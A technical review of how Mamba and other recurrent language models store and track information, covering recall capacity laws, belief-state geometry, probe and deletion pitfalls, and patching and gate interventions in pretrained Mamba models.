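σ² = F/(ND) + 1/D = (F + N)/(ND)

The model answers correctly if the score of the right answer beats the highest score among all the wrong ones. The highest of V random scores with standard deviation σ is typically about σ√(2 ln V). Koren and colleagues use the same σ for every candidate, which gives

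probability of correct recall ≈ Φ(1/σ − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

When F is much larger than N, the probability reaches one half at N × D = 2F ln V. To keep accuracy constant, N × D must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the required product by only 10%. The counting bound on what a state can store requires the same growth, so at a fixed precision no other recurrence can improve on this requirement by more than a constant factor.

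### A worked case

For 16 facts, a vocabulary of 1,024, D = 64 and N = 16, σ² = (16 + 16)/(16 × 64) = 1/32, so 1/σ = 5.66. This exceeds the threshold √(2 ln 1,024) = 3.72 by 1.93, and Φ(1.93) is about 97%.

The table gives the formula's predictions for longer lists and for a larger state, with the same vocabulary and D = 64.

| Number of facts | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | More than 99.9% |
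| 32 | 81% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 44% | 97% |
| 128 | 15% | 81% |

Accuracy falls gradually as facts accumulate, because each stored fact adds a little noise to every answer.

Koren and colleagues trained linear models with many combinations of N and D, and their accuracy closely followed this curve. For multi-query recall, F in the formula becomes 5F/4, because the model also stores some accidental pairs as it reads the queries. In models with several layers, accuracy depended on N times the number of layers. When they varied the vocabulary size up to 50,000, the fit was looser, and accuracy changed somewhat faster than predicted.

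The law is based on only the best of three to five training runs for each size, so it describes what a model can store when training goes well. It does not predict how often training finds the solution.

### Turning the state back into a list of pairs

The state of a trained model looks like noise when printed as a grid of numbers, because each key-value pair is spread over all N coordinates and all the pairs overlap. Koren and colleagues made it readable by multiplying it on one side by the matrix that turns tokens into read addresses, and on the other by the matrix that turns outputs into word scores. The result has a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key. The entry for key k and value u is the same sum as before, with k as the query, so it is close to 1 if the text contained that pair and close to 0 otherwise.

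The recovered table closely matched the true list of pairs. This is the clearest example so far of a full description of what a recurrent state holds. The method uses only the model's parameters, so unlike a linear probe, it doesn't need labelled examples. It also shows what the layer can use. In the linear model, each column contains the scores that the stored pairs would produce if that column's key came next, so the table in effect covers every possible query.

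The inversion also rules out a simpler way of storing the pairs, in which each key has its own coordinate of the state. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues had constructed a Mamba that solves multi-query recall in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, and according to Koren and colleagues, it stores the pairs this way. If trained models did the same, translating only the value side would be enough to read the state, but both sides needed translating.

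The same account explains why one-layer linear models failed when each key appeared several times with different values and the model had to return the latest. Additive writes to the same address blended the values, so the models did no better than guessing among that key's values. Two-layer models with the same total state size solved the task. Koren and colleagues explain that the first layer can look up the old value so that the second can correct it, as the delta rule does in a single layer.

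### From the simplified circuit to a full Mamba

The inversion works neatly because the simplified layer is linear and its state does not decay. A read is then a single matrix multiplication, and two fixed matrices translate the whole state. In a full Mamba layer, decay shrinks older pairs by amounts that depend on the text, and SiLU prevents an exact translation. The evidence that full Mamba models store pairs the same way is that their accuracy follows a curve of the same shape, after the researchers fitted one constant. The patching results also suggest that the method varies somewhat, since most of the full models that Arora and colleagues examined carried the key to the next key's position rather than to the value.

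The method also depends on knowing the task. In these lists, every key and value is a single token, each value comes directly after its key, and the researchers know which tokens are which. In a sentence like "Mara left the lamp in the attic", "lamp" and "attic" are three positions apart. A layer in the middle of a large model might store the lamp's location under a code that combines several words, and no row of the token table would match that code.

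The numbers don't carry over directly to large models either. For one layer with D = 2,560, N = 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula predicts 50% accuracy with about 15,000 stored pairs. Pretrained Mamba-2 models, which must also use their state for everything else in a text, have trouble recalling pairs from far shorter lists. Koren and colleagues tested models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit numbers. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the largest model was the most accurate. This is consistent with the law, but the researchers compared only these trends with it.

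## Small trained models: tracking a hidden situation

In associative recall, the model has to find an answer that is already in the text. State tracking requires the model to work out the answer, because no single token gives the order of the cups after ten swaps. The theorems concern which models could do this for texts of every length. Training experiments show which models learn to do it at the lengths they are trained on, and whether they can still do it on longer texts.

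### Permutations, parity and arithmetic

"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" (2024), which proves that S4 and Mamba stay within TC0, also describes training both on three tasks, each with 60 possible situations. In the hardest task, each token rearranges five objects by an even number of swaps, and tracking the arrangement is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. In the easiest, each token is a number added modulo 60, so order doesn't matter. Order matters in the third task, but TC0 circuits can solve it. The models had to name the current situation after every token, and the paper reports how many layers each design needed to reach 90% accuracy at each sequence length.

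A traditional recurrent network and a modified S4 that computes a full matrix from each token both solved all three tasks with one layer, however long the text. On the two tasks in which order matters, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer texts. The Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more. One of these two tasks is inside TC0, so the theorem cannot explain why it needed more layers. Either these designs cover only part of TC0 or training did not find the solution.

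Those runs used Mamba-1. Lahoti and colleagues tested newer updates on parity and on modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around like hours on a clock. They trained the models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. In the table, a perfect score is 100 and guessing scores about zero.

| | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
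| Mamba-3, rotating by fixed angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The second row shows that the rotation angle has to depend on the token. Many Transformers rotate their queries and keys by angles that depend only on position, and adding that kind of rotation to Mamba-3 did not help it with parity. Mamba-2's score of 47.8 on arithmetic without brackets is well above guessing, although Lahoti and colleagues describe the model as no better than guessing on the arithmetic tasks. Mamba-3's perfect score on parity doesn't mean that it could track the cups, where, unlike in parity, order matters.

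### Tracking variables in a program

Siems and colleagues trained models on Python sessions in which each command reorders five variables. The models learned only by predicting the next token, as language models do, whereas earlier experiments gave models the correct situation after every step.

The researchers trained three models with about 280 million parameters each. Training began with sessions of eight commands and a print after each one, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print after every eighth. DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned the task in all five training runs and stayed accurate in longer sessions with less frequent prints. DeltaNet with β up to 1 and a Transformer both failed. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained Transformer with 0.6 billion parameters. It could follow simple swaps when prints were frequent but lost track of them as prints became less frequent,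 and it never learned general reorderings.

In the successful DeltaNet, the head with β consistently at about 2 was in layer 12. Its keys occupied a much smaller subspace than those of any other head, as one would expect if the keys served only to swap a few stored values. It was also the only head in that layer where restricting β reduced accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that changing how the recurrent state updates makes the answers worse.

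Reordering five variables can take four swaps, and DeltaNet makes only one delta-rule step per token. But a Python command that reorders five variables is many tokens long, which may give the head enough steps.

### How Transformers track the same permutations

Transformers can learn permutation tracking when training supplies the correct order of the objects after every step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models this way on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each model learned one of two methods.

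In the first, the associative algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence. With eight rearrangements, the vector at the last position holds the combined effect of the last two after one round, the last four after two, and all eight after three. A sequence of 100 needs seven rounds. In the middle layers, this vector represents how a stretch of text changes whatever order came before it, rather than the order of the objects at any moment.

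Li and colleagues call the second method the parity-associative algorithm. It first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the rest of the answer in a similar series of rounds.

Li and colleagues distinguished the two methods by patching and probing. For patching, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original vectors for the first part of the sequence at one layer. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, as both methods predict. Linear probes could read the final order from exponentially longer sequences as depth increased. In models of the second type, probes could also read the parity several layers before the full answer, and some early attention heads attended mainly to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps.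 They caution that these patterns are necessary signs of the methods but do not prove that a model implements either one exactly.

Changing only the order of the training examples could alter which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the first method, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the second. Models using either method worked up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly, though those using the first usually generalised further.

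The DeltaNet head updates its state as the text goes on, while these Transformers build the answer layer by layer. Longer texts require more rounds of the Transformers' method, and therefore more layers, but the DeltaNet head can keep using the same update.

### Belief states

In all these tasks, the text determines the situation exactly. When it doesn't, the best a model can do is keep a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden conditions with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. Its three conditions can be called Zero, One and Random, after the token that comes next.

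An observer who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle gives each condition a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0.

| Condition before the token | Belief | Chance of emitting 0 | Product | Condition after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products sum to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 0. Dividing by this sum gives the new belief, with probability 1/3 for Zero, 2/3 for One and 0 for Random. In general, if η is the old belief written as a row of numbers, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one condition to another, then

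η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. After 01, the next token is the random bit. After 10, the process is equally likely to be in state Zero or state One. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases, but the token after it differs. After 01 it is certain to be 0, while after 10 it is 1 with probability 3/4. A model that merged the two beliefs could still give the right probabilities for the next token, but not for the token after it in both cases.

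### Why one diagonal recurrence is not enough

Without the division, the update just multiplies the belief by a matrix that depends on the token. This looks like a state space recurrence, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use only diagonal matrices.

Suppose a layer's state holds the undivided belief in some fixed coordinates. The layer can reproduce the update exactly for every token only if a single change of coordinates makes all the matrices T⁽ˣ⁾ diagonal. This requires the matrices to share a full set of eigenvectors, in which case multiplying them in any order gives the same product.

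The matrices in the example do not commute. From (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), reading 01 gives (0, 0, 1/3), and reading 10 gives (1/6, 1/6, 0), so no diagonal recurrence can carry out these multiplications. This limit applies only to a single recurrence that does the whole update exactly. A Mamba layer's state does depend on token order, because the layer also adds a new term to the state at each token, and several layers with nonlinear functions between them may approximate the belief well.

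Leaving out the division makes the numbers shrink even with full matrices, as in the example of programs with random swaps. Siems and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically but report no results from models trained on it. A belief over every order of ten variables has about 3.6 million entries, so they also considered a table with 100 entries, each giving the probability that a particular position holds a particular value. When a print shows what a position holds, the layer can write a 1 into the matching entry, which undoes any shrinkage there.

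This table remains usable if the program occasionally prints every variable, because that resets the table. But suppose the program repeatedly makes a possible swap of the second and third variables, then prints only the second, which always holds its original value. The third must then hold its original value too, yet its entry goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and eventually vanishes. Siems and colleagues showed these failures for the two most natural linear representations, which leaves open whether a less obvious one could avoid them.

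### Belief geometry in Transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether a Transformer trained only to predict tokens learns to represent belief states. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden conditions and three tokens. A belief over the three conditions is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that result from all possible texts form a fractal that would be hard to produce by accident.

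The researchers trained a small Transformer on text from Mess3, then fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief from the model's 64-number residual stream vector. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the texts and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

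A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's represented beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process, however, the regression worked only on the vectors from all layers together, not on those from the final layer alone, which makes sense because the output no longer depends on distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

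Shai and colleagues expected Mamba to learn the same geometry but did not test this. They also did not test whether the Transformer uses the geometry to update its beliefs.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how a one-layer Transformer could arrive at these beliefs. An exact update needs the previous belief, but attention only adds up contributions from separate tokens. For every earlier token, the trained attention layer added a correction towards the conditions that this token makes more likely. The correction was multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other conditions, so with x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55. The sums formed a different fractal from the correct one. The next part of the Transformer layer, which processes each token separately,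 then warped this fractal into nearly the right shape.

A state space layer with a constant decay of 0.55 could compute the same sum and so start from the same approximation. When x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the Transformer then needed two attention heads, one for each sign, because attention weights cannot be negative. The decays in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 cannot be negative either, so a single constant decay would not work in this case.

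### Transformer, Mamba and LSTM on the same inference tasks

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests small trained models on three tasks. The models include Mamba and an LSTM, an older recurrent network with gates and a nonlinear update. In the first task, the models make predictions about a hidden Markov model with five hidden states, and each sequence uses a newly generated one that is described at the start. The second task reveals a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols one pair at a time, and the best prediction divides the probability equally among the outputs not yet used. The third task is associative recall.

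The first two columns give the average gap, in bits, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the correct prediction. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is.

| | One-to-one mapping (lower is better) | Hidden Markov models (lower is better) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |

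Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba is especially good at carrying beliefs forward as hidden conditions change, but has trouble retrieving arbitrary earlier items. Mamba's small error on the hidden Markov models suggests that it learned something close to the right update, despite its diagonal recurrence. The ranking of Mamba against the Transformer is less certain. Another Transformer in the same paper, with almost the same number of parameters as the one in the table, had an error of only 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models, about 650 times smaller. Mamba also had more parameters, 3.77 million compared with 2.7 million for each Transformer.

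Entropy is also an incomplete measure, because a model that gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9, although at least one of the models must be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked the full distributions for their Transformers but reported only entropy for Mamba. They also describe the target as the next symbol in one place and as the hidden condition in another.

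The LSTM probably failed because of how it was trained. One-layer traditional recurrent networks solved every permutation task in the 2024 experiments, and their nonlinear updates let them rescale a belief at each step.

Agarwal and colleagues also plotted the vectors from Mamba's final layer, which formed five clusters, one for each hidden condition. Within a cluster, the more and less certain cases fell in different parts. The plot shows that the vectors reflect which condition is most likely, but it is a looser test than the regression Shai and colleagues used, and it gives little evidence about the recurrent state itself.

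### When the best probe finds the wrong direction

A probe can find information that the model does not use, and this objection applies to all these belief maps. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested it on the original Mess3 Transformer from Shai and colleagues. They moved the model's activations along the directions a probe had found, to shift the belief by a known amount, and compared the new output with the output that the shifted belief implies.

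They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. A third method learned directions by optimising the effect of interventions on the output.

| | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after intervention | Variance of activations along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
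| Optimised for intervention | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Ordinary regression was by far the best at decoding the belief and by far the worst at changing the output. The reason is how it sets its weights. If the directions are uncorrelated with one another, each one gets a weight of

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

In ordinary regression the penalty is zero, so a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, while a nearly constant direction with variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001 gets a weight of 10. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001. Ordinary regression can therefore give large weights to tiny variations that have almost no effect on the rest of the network.

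These results are stronger evidence against the original probe than against the claim that the Transformer represents beliefs, because the ridge directions changed the output almost exactly as the shifted belief required. But Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing interventions, so a researcher who looked only at decoding accuracy would have chosen the wrong probe. They found the same pattern when they probed Llama-2-7B, a pretrained Transformer, for people's birth years. Interventions along the ordinary regression direction did no better than leaving the model alone, while those along the ridge direction roughly halved the error.

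### Removing a variable completely

Researchers often check a probe by deleting the direction it found and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can fail because the information remains elsewhere in the vector. If two coordinates both hold the parity of a string, a new probe can still read parity after one is deleted. The model might depend on either coordinate, so the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether it needs parity.

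Jiang trained four-layer models of several designs on three tasks: parity, rearrangements of three objects, and the nesting depth of brackets. When Jiang deleted the direction a probe used, a newly fitted probe worked as well as the first. For parity in Mamba, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

To remove a variable more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe, deleted its direction and fitted another, until the probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The table gives the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that these deletions removed. For the brackets, the figure is for deleting only the first 32 directions, because deleting even 100 random ones did considerable damage.

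| | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 95% | 46% | 97% | At most 0.1% |
| Rearranging three objects | 97% | 97% | 98% | 1% to 4% |
| Bracket depth, 32 directions | 83% | 56% | 67% | 1% to 4% |

Deleting a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9% on the first two tasks, so these results change the conclusion completely. But the deletions for parity and rearrangements were in the last layer, and the variable was also the answer the model had to output. The output matrix reads that layer's vector linearly, so removing everything a linear probe can read was almost certain to hurt performance. The bracket results are more informative because those deletions were in earlier layers, which shows that later processing depended on the deleted directions.

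In one of the four Mamba models trained on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy but did not affect the model's own accuracy. Parity presumably survived in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that a variable is absent.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the layer where deleting the probe's direction harms the model most. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained 24-layer Mamba on the bracket task. The probe reached its highest accuracy, 99.0%, in the last layer, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3 points.

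All of Jiang's probes and deletions act on the residual stream after each block. The Mamba code returns a block's output separately from the residual stream it will be added to, so a researcher who saves only the residual stream misses that block's output. Deleting a variable from the residual stream does not change the recurrent states of that layer or the layers below it, so those states may still hold the information and supply it again at a later token.

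## Interventions in pretrained Mamba models

A Mamba model pretrained on ordinary text stores many kinds of information across dozens of layers, whereas the recurrent state of a model trained only to recall pairs or track cups holds little beyond what that task needs. Researchers use activation patching and other interventions to find out which layers of a pretrained model handle what. The first such studies, in 2024, tested whether methods developed for Transformers also worked on Mamba-1.

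### Locating and editing facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studied facts that Mamba-1 2.8B learned in training, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. The model stores these facts in its parameters rather than its recurrent state, but the state still has to carry information about Jordan to the token where the model answers.

The researchers ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with Pelé's name, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They then restored one vector from the Jordan run in the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

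effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream vector had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name, in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, from about layer 47 of 64 onwards. Pythia-2.8B showed much the same pattern, but its components had more distinct roles. The blocks that process each token separately mattered at the subject, and the attention layers mattered at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, what the layers read from their recurrent states mattered mainly at the end, like Pythia's attention, but no component mattered only at the subject.

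Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix W. ROME treats W as a store that returns the vector Wk for an input k. It takes the input k\* that reaches W at the subject's last token and searches for an output v\* that would make the model give a new answer. The simplest change that makes W return v\* for k\* is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*·k\*)

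This is the delta rule with β = 1, applied to a model's parameters instead of its state. ROME is also designed to leave other facts unchanged.

The researchers tested 2,000 edits at every layer on each of a Mamba block's three large matrices, which produce the main vector, the output gate and the block's final output. They checked whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held for rephrased prompts, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers. Edits to the output matrix worked best. Edits to any of the three matrices worked over a range of early and middle layers, though edits to the gate matrix suddenly failed in some middle layers.

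The results show that ROME works on both architectures, but they reveal little about the recurrent state. An edit that changes which sport the model associates with Jordan doesn't show how the model stores information given only in the prompt, such as where Mara left the lamp.

### Choosing the right name

In the next task, the prompt contains the answer. For example, "Mara, Tom and Ines went to the attic. Ines and Mara gave a lamp to" should continue with "Tom", the only name that appears once. Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 small, a Transformer, solves a two-name version. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), attention heads at the last token attend mainly to the right name and copy it. Other heads suppress the repeated name, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

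A circuit is a small set of components that together perform a task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit for indirect object identification in a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The model answers about 96% of prompts for this task correctly.

A search for the layers that carry names from one token to another began by blocking this transfer everywhere, giving every layer's convolution the inputs from a prompt with a different name. The search then unblocked one layer at a time, always the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always unblocked first, and layers 15 and 39 were in every final set, across all the sentence templates and name changes.

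Patching the parts of layer 39's short convolution separately showed that it moves each name forward by one token. The layer therefore writes "Mara" to its state at the comma that follows. In the small recall models, a similar shift brings a key together with its value, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain what the shift achieves in layer 39.

They also changed the input to layer 39's recurrence. For each name, they averaged this input over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's answer more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the layer receives each name as a consistent vector that researchers can add or remove.

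The averages for the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they did not work well in place of the two repeated names, so an earlier layer must already have marked those names as repeats. Layer 39 passes on the useful information almost entirely at the last token, as the copying heads in GPT-2 do, although it gets this information from its recurrent state. It remained unknown how the earlier layers recognise a repeated name and how the later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer.

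### Attention knockout

In a Transformer, attention knockout sets one attention weight to zero, which stops one token from attending to another. Mamba's hidden attention matrix has a corresponding entry, but Sharma and colleagues found that the model could often still refer to a token after they deleted this entry. The short convolution spreads each token over the next three positions, so information about the token still gets through. They instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average, which keeps its information from reaching any later token.

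In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to deleting single entries and extended the method to Mamba-2. Their prompts gave a subject and then a relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last token from reading one part of the prompt in nine consecutive layers at a time. The table summarises the results on 672 facts that all the models they compared had answered correctly.

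| What the last token cannot read | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers |
| Relation | Matters in later layers | Matters in later layers | Matters most in early layers |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |
| Itself | Drop, then a sharp rise in the last layers | Little effect | Little effect |

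Llama 3 and Mistral also relied on the subject, so this reliance does not seem to depend on the architecture. The small effect of the first token is harder to interpret, because *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found unusually large hidden attention weights on that token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, one of the models Endy and colleagues tested.

Nobody has explained the result in the last row. When Endy and colleagues stopped Mamba-1's last token from reading its own contribution in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been.

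Another experiment divided the model's channels into thirds by how quickly their states decay. Blocking the subject only in the slowest third had almost the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest third had little or no effect. The update rule predicts this, because a fast-decaying channel has lost most of the subject's contribution by the last token.

A drop in performance in these experiments shows that the model needs the blocked connection. If performance does not drop, this is weaker evidence that the connection is unnecessary, because information can still leak through neighbouring tokens. Knockout also cannot show whether a model that fails at a task had stored the answer.

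### A phone book with the question first

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) addresses that problem with a task that needs very little storage. The prompt begins with a request for one person's phone number, followed by a phone book with one entry per line, and ends with the same request. Because the name comes before the phone book, the model needs to store only one ten-digit number, which takes about 34 bits.

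The experiments used two Mamba-2 models: an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter code model from Mistral. Although each of the Nvidia model's 56 layers has a state of 1,048,576 numbers, accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew. An earlier study by Waleffe and colleagues found that Mamba does much worse than Transformers when the question comes first.

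Yarden and colleagues then added the word "target" in front of the requested entry. This adds at most two tokens and no information that can't be inferred from the question. Accuracy still fell as phone books got longer, but much less than without it. In long phone books, the marker more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy.

To find out whether the model had stored the answer, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to identify the requested person's profession from each layer's recurrent state. The probes worked in earlier layers, and more accurately, when the prompt marked that person's entry than when it did not.

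Each of these probes has about 21 million weights and was trained on only 12,000 prompts, but the researchers scored them on separate prompts, so memorisation cannot have inflated the results. A linear probe could still miss some information, but the same kind of probe did better on marked entries. This suggests that the unmarked version fails at least partly because the layers store the answer poorly, and not only because they fail to read it.

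### Changing the gates of ten tokens

To store the requested number, a Mamba-2 head should have large selection gates at the number's ten digits and small ones at the entries that follow. Yarden and colleagues found that when the entry was marked, the gates distinguished the requested digits from other digits more clearly and earlier in the network than when it was unmarked.

They tested whether this difference in the gates causes the difference in accuracy. They ran the model on the marked prompt and saved the gates at the ten digits of the requested number. Then they ran it on the unmarked prompt, substituting the saved gates at the same digits and letting everything else run normally. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked prompt.

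The intervention replaced the gates for ten tokens in every layer. In the Nvidia model, which has 56 layers with 128 heads each, that is 71,680 gate values. The intervention targets specific tokens precisely but reveals little so far about which layers or heads matter.

Multiplying the existing gates at the ten digits by a constant also worked. With a large enough factor, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and with a factor below 1, it could fall almost to zero. The recurrent state therefore has enough room for the number, and the later layers can retrieve it. However, the researchers had to know where the requested number was to choose which gates to enlarge, so this is a diagnostic test and not a practical fix.

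### Relevance reaches the gates too late

A head's gate depends only on the current token's residual stream vector, so that vector must already indicate that a digit belongs to the requested number. This takes several lower layers, which have to keep the requested name in their states while they process the preceding entries, match it against the name in the current entry, and pass the result on to the digits.

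Each layer writes a token to its state only once. If the model first detects that a digit is relevant at layer 15, layer 5 has already written that digit with an ordinary gate and cannot write it again. A Transformer can still look up the entry in its cache after the phone book has ended.

Yarden and colleagues followed this process through the layers by training probes to tell the requested entry from the others at the last digit of each entry. They trained the probes first on the residual stream vector and then on the gates of all the heads in a layer. The table combines these results with the earlier measurements.

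| Measurement | Entry marked | Entry not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance in the residual stream vector | Easy to read after one or two layers | Takes nearly 10 layers to level off |
| Relevance in the gates | Becomes readable gradually, over about 10 layers | The same gradual rise, starting later |
| Difference between gates at requested and other digits | Appears earlier and is larger | Appears later and is smaller |
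| Answer in the recurrent state | Readable in earlier layers | Readable later and less accurately |

The researchers also repeated the gate substitution for the first layer only, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Each added layer in a continuous stretch of the early to middle network raised accuracy a little, and later layers made little difference. The layers that matter most for storing the number are therefore among those where the unmarked gates do not yet reflect its relevance.

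Substituting the whole residual stream vector, which changes the write address B and the read address C as well as the gate, produced almost the same pattern as substituting only the gates. This suggests that the main problem is poor gates rather than poor addresses.

The residual stream takes several layers to show that an entry is relevant, and the gates take several more. Some delay is expected because the gates depend on the residual stream. But in some of the layers that matter most, a probe can already read relevance perfectly from the residual stream while the gates still barely reflect it, so these layers do not use information that is available to them.

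This second delay could come from training. Picking out one entry because of a request hundreds of tokens earlier rarely helps a model predict ordinary text, so the gates may never have learned to use such information. The delay could also come from the design, which requires the model to put all the relevant context into one token's vector before a gate can depend on it. Yarden and colleagues suggest both explanations, but their experiments don't distinguish between them. Or the direction the probes found may be too weak to affect the gates much, as happened with the ordinary regression probe for belief states.

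State size still matters when the question comes after the phone book. The experiments also cover only one artificial task and two Mamba-2 models. Yarden and colleagues expect similar behaviour in Mamba-3, but no available Mamba-3 model was large enough to do the task reliably.

### The state sink

Interventions can also mislead, especially when researchers choose which heads to study based on a strong internal signal. Jiang and Zhang examined heads whose gates are unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. They call this pattern the state sink, after the attention sink in Transformers. The two sinks have different causes, because a Mamba head's gates don't have to sum to 1 as softmax weights do.

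In Mamba-2 2.7B, 254 of the 5,120 heads had gates that were elevated at the opening marker but not at the other kinds of boundary token. The output of these specialist heads was suppressed, and the resulting increase in prediction loss was measured in nats. An increase of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

They then chose a second set of 254 heads, this time those with the highest activation. The two sets had only 13 heads in common. The next table shows how much suppressing each set raised the loss, compared with suppressing the same number of random heads. It covers the first eight tokens of a text and the prediction of newlines. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each set has 251 heads, of which 11 are shared.

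| | Specialist heads | High-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The two sets of heads have similar effects in the larger model, but the high-activation heads matter much more in the smaller one. A researcher who tried only one selection rule could have reported whichever set that rule produced as the circuit for handling boundaries.

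The few shared heads account for part of the similarity. At the start of a text in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the high-activation set has no measurable effect without its 13 shared heads. But in every row, at least one set still has a clear effect without them, so the shared heads are not the whole circuit.

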